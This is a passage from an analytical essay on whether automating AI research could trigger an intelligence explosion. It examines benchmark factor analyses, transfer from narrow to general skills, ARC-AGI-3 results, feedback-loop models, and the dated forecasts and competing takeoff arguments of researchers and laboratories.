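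Krakauer also subtracted the general component and examined the correlations that remained. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24, which the paper interprets as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. However, subtracting a general component makes the remaining correlations negative on average even without specialisation. With five benchmarks that all correlate equally, each remaining correlation would be exactly −0.25, so the average is not evidence of trade-offs between skills. The individual correlations may be more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, while school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80.

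The paper's "most consequential result" is a shift in what the general component measures. When Krakauer added DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, the component's direction turned by 6.4 degrees, far more than in the analysis with four benchmarks. That is still a very small turn, since the weights before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

For models released after September 2024, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell to 64 per cent and a second component appeared. This period includes the first models trained to reason at length, so some real change would not be surprising. But the sample contains only four models, too few for parallel analysis, and no second component passed that test in any earlier period or in the full data. The 2026 analysis of 156 models also found only one factor, although it pooled models of different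 sizes and dates, which would make a general factor look stronger.

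## Whether gains in narrow skills would become general gains

If language models do have a general ability, there is a simple argument that an intelligence explosion would reach every kind of work:

1. Models have a general ability that helps with most intellectual tasks.
2. AI research draws on this ability, so models with more of it do better AI research.
3. Better AI research produces models with more of it.
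4. So each round of improvement raises the general ability, and with it everything else that models do.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly that scores on different tests correlate across models. The third premise is about how a model changes when developers train it differently. Suppose that across 50 models, every 10 extra points in coding go with 8 extra points in legal work, because richer companies buy more training data for both. If a laboratory doubled the coding exercises in its training, its model might gain 10 points in coding and none in law. The correlation would still help a customer guess which existing model is better at law, but it wouldn't predict the effect of more coding practice. Experiments that do change the training have given mixed results, and they tested transfer only between subjects with right answers.

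The second premise could fail too. Cunningham and colleagues note that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems without being good at much else. If much of AI research consists of such problems, a model could excel at it with little general ability.

Chalmers's version of the argument requires only that other abilities "loosely track" the self-amplifying one. If programming is the self-amplifying ability, for example, then enough of it must eventually bring any given level of scientific ability. This would hold if scientific ability rose by one point for every tenfold increase in programming ability, but not if scientific ability levelled off.

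Chalmers also points out that the two abilities need not occur in the same system. An AI that is very good at programming but bad at law might still build another AI that is good at law. He suspects that enough abilities are linked in this way to make any intelligence explosion an interesting one. The weak point in this argument is that the first AI needs some way to tell good legal work from bad. If it has no legal judgement, it has to get that information from data or from lawyers, which is slow and expensive.

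### What larger training runs have improved

Pretraining provides better evidence for generality than correlations do, because it is an intervention that raises many skills at once. If a developer trains a small model and a large one with the same recipe on the same kind of text, the large one will usually be better at translation, arithmetic, programming and answering legal questions.

The blogger Scott Alexander relies on this record in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power keep outperforming methods that rely on human expertise. Alexander argues that people who treat intelligence as one general thing have built better AI systems than people who think about it differently. On this view, an intelligence explosion requires only that intelligence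 exist in the fuzzy way that most concepts do.

Narrow skills could more plausibly produce general gains by improving pretraining. If skill at coding helps AI researchers find a more efficient way to pretrain, the next model will improve at everything that pretraining improves, even if skill at coding doesn't itself turn into skill at law. So far, extra training compute has raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index at a nearly steady rate over many orders of magnitude, and better algorithms should do the same if they work like more compute.

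However, the index measures tasks that a program can score, so it is weaker evidence about other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running finished models faster or getting more out of them, and less with designing new networks. Running a model faster gives a laboratory more AI workers, but it doesn't give them new skills.

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, interprets the same history differently. He thinks the focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. Chollet (2025) says in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining has stopped improving "true generalization".

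### Objections to a single scale of intelligence

A graph of an intelligence explosion plots intelligence against time, which presupposes that all systems can be ranked from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any such ranking is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against one another.

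Suppose one system scores 90 in coding and 40 in negotiation, and another scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the first system leads by 65 to 60. If negotiation counts three times as much as coding, the second leads by 60 to 52.5. We might have used a general factor to set the weights, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that "general intelligence" names anything so unified. They point out that IQ test scores may correlate with wider abilities in people but not in machines. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, and never to pass through a stage where its abilities resemble ours.

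This is a good objection to statements such as "AI is now twice as intelligent", but it is weaker against the idea of an explosion. If a new model is better than the old one at everything, it scores higher under any weights. The choice of weights matters only when some abilities improve and others don't, which is the case in dispute here. We can also drop the single scale and ask about each ability separately, as Chalmers does. The practical consequences of an explosion would come from particular abilities, such as science or weapons design, whether or not anyone could combine them into one score.

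In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet made the more radical objection that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

The reply came in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI.) The theorem covers all possible problems, including ones in which the past tells us nothing about the future, but the real world contains far more regularity than that. The reply illustrates the point with rules for predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. Another, known as Laplace's rule, learns from the flips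 so far:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the fixed rule is best, but Laplace's rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred flips. If the coin lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the fixed rule stays badly wrong, while Laplace's rule gives about 8 per cent after 7 heads in 100 flips. A person can do better than either rule by noticing a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Some methods are therefore more general than others in our world, even though none is completely general.

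That answers the argument from the theorem, but it doesn't show whether a particular way of improving AI makes the AI more general. For example, a laboratory could spend a year adjusting the fixed rule for one coin after another and never arrive at Laplace's rule.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet's later definition of intelligence, from 2019, offers a way to tell narrow gains from general ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives it as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". Forethought describes this as capability per unit of input, which can include training data, computing power and built-in knowledge. By this definition, a model that needs a million practice games to reach a standard that a person reaches in ten is as skilled as the person but less intelligent. A laboratory could therefore make its models much better at thousands of tasks without making them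 any more intelligent in this sense.

Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tries to measure learning efficiency with 135 small games that come without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level, a system that finishes gets:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score can't exceed 100 per cent, and the human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent.

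In January 2026, Chollet (2026) still maintained in *ARC Prize 2025* that models could reason well only in areas their knowledge covered. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Scores then improved rapidly, and Chollet had said at the test's release that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

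| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official, with earlier reasoning discarded |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's settings, with earlier reasoning kept |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard, with notes carried forward |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Special adapter from the provider |

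The July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December score from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. If GPT-6 Astra was equally efficient on every level, a score of 62.7 per cent means it took about a quarter more actions than the human player.

Changes in the test conditions explain some of the rise, as the two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show. Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software written for the benchmark. The rise is still strong evidence that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar games, and a leading sceptic designed the test and endorsed it in advance.

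This result does not show that models now learn as efficiently as people by Chollet's full definition. The score counts only actions in the game, not the reasoning between them or the training beforehand. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $26,000. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games since March. The tasks are still checkable, because the game signals when a level is complete. In a remark that Willison reproduces, Chollet said that passing the first ARC benchmark proves a system has some ability to adapt but gives little indication of how much.

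One earlier result shows that a narrow gain may not spread at all. With agent software that people had written for one of the games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

### Two capabilities, one feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues model this kind of failure by separating narrow capability, the ability to improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, the ability to do most other valuable work. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. Gains in algorithmic efficiency can therefore speed up further gains through narrow capability, whatever happens to broad capability.

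The link between the two is the passthrough, the percentage rise in broad capability that comes from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency:

growth rate of broad capability = passthrough × growth rate of efficiency

If the passthrough is constant, broad capability accelerates whenever efficiency does. If it shrinks as algorithms improve, broad capability accelerates only when:

response of research speed + response of the passthrough > 1

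Each response is the percentage change that follows a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. If the first response is 1.2, gains in efficiency speed up further gains. The table uses this value and shows the effect of three values of the second response after efficiency has doubled ten times.

| Response of the passthrough | Growth rate of efficiency | Passthrough | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
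| 0 | 4 times the original | Unchanged | 4 times the original |
| −0.1 | 4 times the original | Half the original | Twice the original |
| −0.3 | 4 times the original | An eighth of the original | Half the original |

In the bottom row, a laboratory's algorithms would improve four times as fast as at the start, while AI would improve at most of the work customers want only half as fast as at the start. If the passthrough began at one and kept shrinking in this way, broad capability could never rise more than about 28-fold, even if efficiency grew without limit.

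Scarce training data could reduce the passthrough from narrow to general gains. Existing methods might be enough for models to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which good training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. They also acknowledge that dividing narrow from broad acceleration is a strong simplification, since a narrow acceleration would probably cover much of software and mathematics as well as AI research.

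Nobody has measured how the passthrough is changing. The steady effect of training compute on benchmark scores suggests that the passthrough is roughly constant for checkable skills. The rapid rise in the share of freelance projects that agents complete is some evidence that it hasn't fallen sharply for other work, but companies were also buying more chips and data during that time.

A shrinking passthrough would also weaken the economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips. Customers pay mostly for what a model can do, so better algorithms for training the next model are worth little to them until that model does more useful work.

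### Growth spurts

The narrow loop can run into a similar problem inside AI research itself, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model development than others. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve, the computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the two efficiencies, total efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

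Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 2, so that total efficiency A is 1, and AI improves only the second. Doubling the second process's efficiency, A₂, to 4 raises the total to 1.33. Raising A₂ to 20 gives a total of 1.82, and raising it to 200 gives 1.98. Even a perfect second process would only double the total. A 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises total efficiency by 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only 0.09 per cent once A₂ has reached 20.

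Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Early on, it may look just like the start of an explosion, because better AI is producing better AI at a rising rate. Growth then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too. The size of the spurt depends on the share of computing power used by the process AI can't improve. If that share starts at a tenth, perfecting everything else would raise total efficiency tenfold.

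A spurt can also end because the process being improved is near its limit, as when code already runs almost as fast as the chip allows. A laboratory could still have several spurts in a row, especially if its researchers moved to whichever part of the work AI had not yet mastered.

### When one measure goes to infinity and another stops at 100 per cent

An infinite result on one measure of capability may correspond to only a small gain on another. Forethought gives the example of mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI does hour-long tasks, and its reliability rises by two percentage points a month.

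| Month | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same system, but the middle column shows only steady progress to a perfect score, while the right-hand column has a singularity in month five. Forethought compares this to a "coordinate singularity" in physics, an infinity that comes from the way something is measured, such as the one at the edge of a black hole.

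If a measure goes to infinity, so does its logarithm, so a researcher can use either to look for a singularity. The choice of measure matters when one has a maximum or covers abilities that the other leaves out.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean a model could do tasks like those in METR's benchmark, at any length, without failing. Forethought notes that such a model might still be bad at learning from few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas, since the benchmark doesn't test these abilities. Another system might solve far harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power.

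Algorithmic efficiency has the same limitation as a measure. A laboratory with unlimited effective computing power could solve many problems, but its models might still stop improving at work that no program can score. AI could therefore remain worse than people at some things even after an explosion in efficiency.

### How a narrow acceleration could spill over

A narrow system might still discover something that makes the next system broadly capable. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a method that lets a model learn from far less data and keep updating its weights while people use it.

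Such a method would address the main reason that uncheckable skills lag behind, which is that good feedback is scarce. Suppose a model needs 100,000 expert judgements to learn to write sound engineering reports, and experts can supply 1,000 a year. Collecting them would take a century. If a new method needed only 1,000, it would take one year. Chalmers describes this kind of link, in which skill at building AI brings the capacity to build systems with other skills. Learning the same skill from fewer judgements would also be a gain in intelligence by Chollet's definition.

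An automated laboratory wouldn't need judgement about engineering to search for a method that learns from few examples, because learning efficiency is partly checkable. It could give each candidate method 100 examples of an unfamiliar kind of mathematics problem and score the trained model on problems it hasn't seen. It is uncertain whether a method that learned mathematics quickly would learn professional judgement as quickly. Experts disagree far more about professional judgements than about the answers to mathematics problems, and a model that learns fast from a few judgements may also learn the quirks of whoever made them.

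A convincing test of whether narrow gains spill over into other fields would keep the data and computing power the same and change only the algorithms. A laboratory could train one model with the old algorithms and another with those its AI had discovered on checkable tasks. Professionals in several fields that played no part in the search would judge both models' work without knowing which was which. The laboratory would also record how much expert feedback each model needed to reach a fixed standard in a new field. If that amount kept falling from one generation to the next, narrow progress would be turning into broad progress. Better scores in coding and mathematics would not show this, and neither would better scores in other fields if the developer had bought new training data for them.

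The fields would have to change regularly, since developers would start to train for any that they knew about.

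## What forecasters and researchers expect, and why they disagree

No laboratory has published such a test, and most of the other quantities that govern the feedback loop are nearly as uncertain. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion therefore depend heavily on judgement. Different forecasts also concern different events, which makes forecasters seem to disagree more than they do.

### Forecasts with a date

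Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research will soon need no people. METR (2025) asked instead about a sudden rise in the pace of progress. Its respondents were eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist with a start-up in the field, gave his odds to Der Spiegel for Schlak's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (2026). OpenAI has a target date but has not published odds.

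| Date | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR's experts | Before 2029, two years with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2023 | Median 20% |
| August 2025 | METR's superforecasters | The same | Median 8% |
| May 2026 | Clark | An AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | 30% by the end of 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
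| July 2026 | Clune | Self-improving AI | About 10% within two years, 50% within five |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |

Clark's 60 per cent and the experts' 20 per cent are compatible, because Clark's figure is the chance that AI will be able to automate research, while the experts' figure is for METR's event, a rise in the pace of progress. Someone who thinks automation has a one-in-three chance of causing that acceleration could accept both. METR's event also has an earlier deadline in practice. It requires two years of fast progress that end before 2029, so they have to begin by January 2027, and a system that automated research in mid-2028 would come too late to count.

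Effective compute combines the number of chips with the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. If it grew twelvefold a year from 2018 to 2023, fourfold from computing power and threefold from algorithms, METR's event would require growth of about 1,700-fold a year for two years, which fits three years of the earlier growth into each year. That baseline ends before the first reasoning models, which seem to have raised the pace, so progress would have to speed up less than threefold from its recent rate.

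METR also asked what would change the forecasters' minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8 to 18 per cent, while the experts' would rise only from 20 to 20.5. The experts put the probability of the acceleration above 50 per cent only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. With so few participants, one or two people could shift these medians a lot.

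In a remark quoted by ForkLog, Clark concludes that if fully automated research hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach probably has a deficiency that people will have to invent something to fix.

OpenAI's target is harder to score. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI has since said that it met that goal by its own measurements. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but the definition doesn't include a success rate. In October the company's agents completed only 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, though an intern gets help too. According to Fortune (2026), the system planned for 2028 would set its own research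 questions. High-level planning is the work that OpenAI's agents have done least so far.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked a panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in one set, or 33 per cent. That is a small sample, but the institute had already found that forecasters underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

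The best-known forecast of automated coding moved later during 2025. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does all the coding of a leading company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. In April 2025, one of its models gave a median of 2027, with an 80 per cent range from 2025 to 2039. An updated version in May gave 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2052. By December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the April forecast. Most of that change came from a better model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less from new evidence.

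Nobody can score a median forecast of 2027 yet. But a date that moves two years in a month because the forecasters changed their model is a poor guide to the actual year, and the 26-year range better reflects what they knew. The model still depends heavily on its inputs, as Jaffe and Sherburn showed by giving it a faster trend in research taste.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a newer survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a forecast that should be easier to check. Panellists predicted when AI would succeed on 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR estimated that in early 2026 AI could succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half. If that length kept doubling every four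 months, it would pass eight hours in under ten months, well before any of these dates. The panel may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but its record on benchmarks suggests that it could be underestimating the pace of progress.

### What researchers said in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the reasons for their views. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement.

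Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Lab researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another prove false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one student said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

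The sample can't show how common these views are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also took place before agents began doing much of the laboratories' daily work.

### The case for a fast takeoff

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that an explosion is possible. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Clark, Pachocki and Clune. The paper gives no probability of an explosion, but it tentatively extrapolates that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that last months.

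They argue that AI may automate AI research before most other jobs, because the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of them, while such companies now employ thousands. Better algorithms would then enlarge that workforce. If the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

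That range comes from Ho and Whitfill, but it leaves out their estimate of just under one from OpenAI's inputs. Chan and colleagues also suggest that because progress would slow dramatically if laboratories had a tenth of their researchers, a much larger workforce could speed it up substantially. This doesn't follow if experiments are the bottleneck. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting the staff to a tenth would reduce research effort by 82 per cent, but increasing it tenfold would less than double research effort.

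Clark also argues that AI could automate research without being very creative, because the field mostly advances when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it. He thinks brilliant ideas such as the transformer are rare, and that AI that did only the routine work would still improve itself, though more slowly. The history of pretraining is evidence against this argument, because the transformer and a better way to divide computing power account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced. Without another idea that good, a laboratory might progress much more slowly than Clark expects.

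### The case for a strong but bounded acceleration

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models now help to improve themselves but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that friction reduces the gains from each round of improvement. He says agents are good at raising one score at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert remembers people being excited during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

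He also doubts that a laboratory can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher can direct three or four, fewer can direct 30 or 40, and hardly any could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to try the same solutions, as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project did until people gave them different starting points. But by October a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running agents worth at least $23,000 a day, so people may be able to use more agents than Lambert thought.

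The last source of friction is office politics. Research leaders decide which projects get scarce chips, and they are unlikely to give an AI billions of dollars' worth of them for unsupervised experiments.

Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", but whether it does depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly only because chips and algorithms have kept improving exponentially. On that index, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence against Lambert's expectation, at least for now.

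He and the people who expect a fast takeoff disagree mainly about research taste. If AI learns to choose research directions as well as the best people, much of the friction disappears. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Der Spiegel that the real gap is verification, because an AI that can't tell whether its work is good may stop improving after one round. TasteVal results suggest that models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments, but only where they get a score as feedback.

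The two sides also disagree about whether computing power will limit progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and accept that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. They hope that AI will learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Anyone who doubts this should expect the supply of chips to limit progress, and that supply depends on more than money. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

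### The case for neither

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world about as quickly as electricity or the internet did. Even if AI does improve itself, they expect that people and organisations will adopt it slowly and that progress will run into physical barriers. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

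El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that no one has observed sustained self-improvement. He says that experimental systems improve for a round or two and then level off, and that people invented every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. This last claim has held up fairly well, since OpenAI's pretraining researchers still credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind two models released in 2026.

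El Louadi's graphs are much less convincing. One shows AI's prediction error falling smoothly, with no sign of acceleration. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a standard scaling formula, so it would have stayed smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own improvement. Another shows yearly gains on a knowledge test shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply, but models that score near the top of a test can't gain many more points, however quickly they improve.

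A sceptic can accept that AI is already helping to build better AI and still doubt that a fast takeoff will follow. So far, each equal gain in capability has required multiplying the computing power used, and self-improvement might not keep up with that growing need for computing power. Some sceptics also think language models won't lead to human-level AI. Even if they are right, language models that write good code could help researchers find whatever comes next.

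Lambert disagrees with the normal-technology view mainly about whether gains in coding will carry over to messy work whose results can't be checked. If they don't, we should expect slow adoption. Lambert thinks AI could soon be good enough to stand in for most remote workers, though its strengths would differ from theirs. The rapid rise in the share of freelance projects that agents complete supports Lambert's view, but employers have so far reported little effect on productivity.

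People who expect a fast takeoff differ from those who don't mostly over how long each round of improvement would take. AI could shorten a round to weeks if it needs only code and chips, but could do much less to speed up one that includes a drug trial, a new factory or a company learning to work differently. METR's superforecasters seem to have reasoned along these lines. Their median probability was below 0.5 per cent for each of four extreme social effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the experts' medians were all above 18 per cent. The gap remained when METR told both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration in AI.

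### What the forecasters stand to gain

Clark and Pachocki work for companies that need investors to believe in rapid progress. Clune's start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. Anthropic published its research agenda on the subject in the same week as Clark's forecast, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called the agenda partly "a positioning play". Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint about laboratories in general.

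These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong. Clark relied mostly on public benchmarks, which anyone can check, and the step from routine engineering to new ideas would be the weakest part of his case even if someone else had made it. Financial interests also don't predict the forecasts very well, since Clune's odds for the next two years are far lower than Clark's. Academics have reputations to protect too, and expressing doubt helps them do that.

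A company's interest in the outcome matters more when outsiders can't check its claims, as with OpenAI's judgment that it met its own intern goal. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Outsiders could then estimate the strength of the feedback loop themselves.
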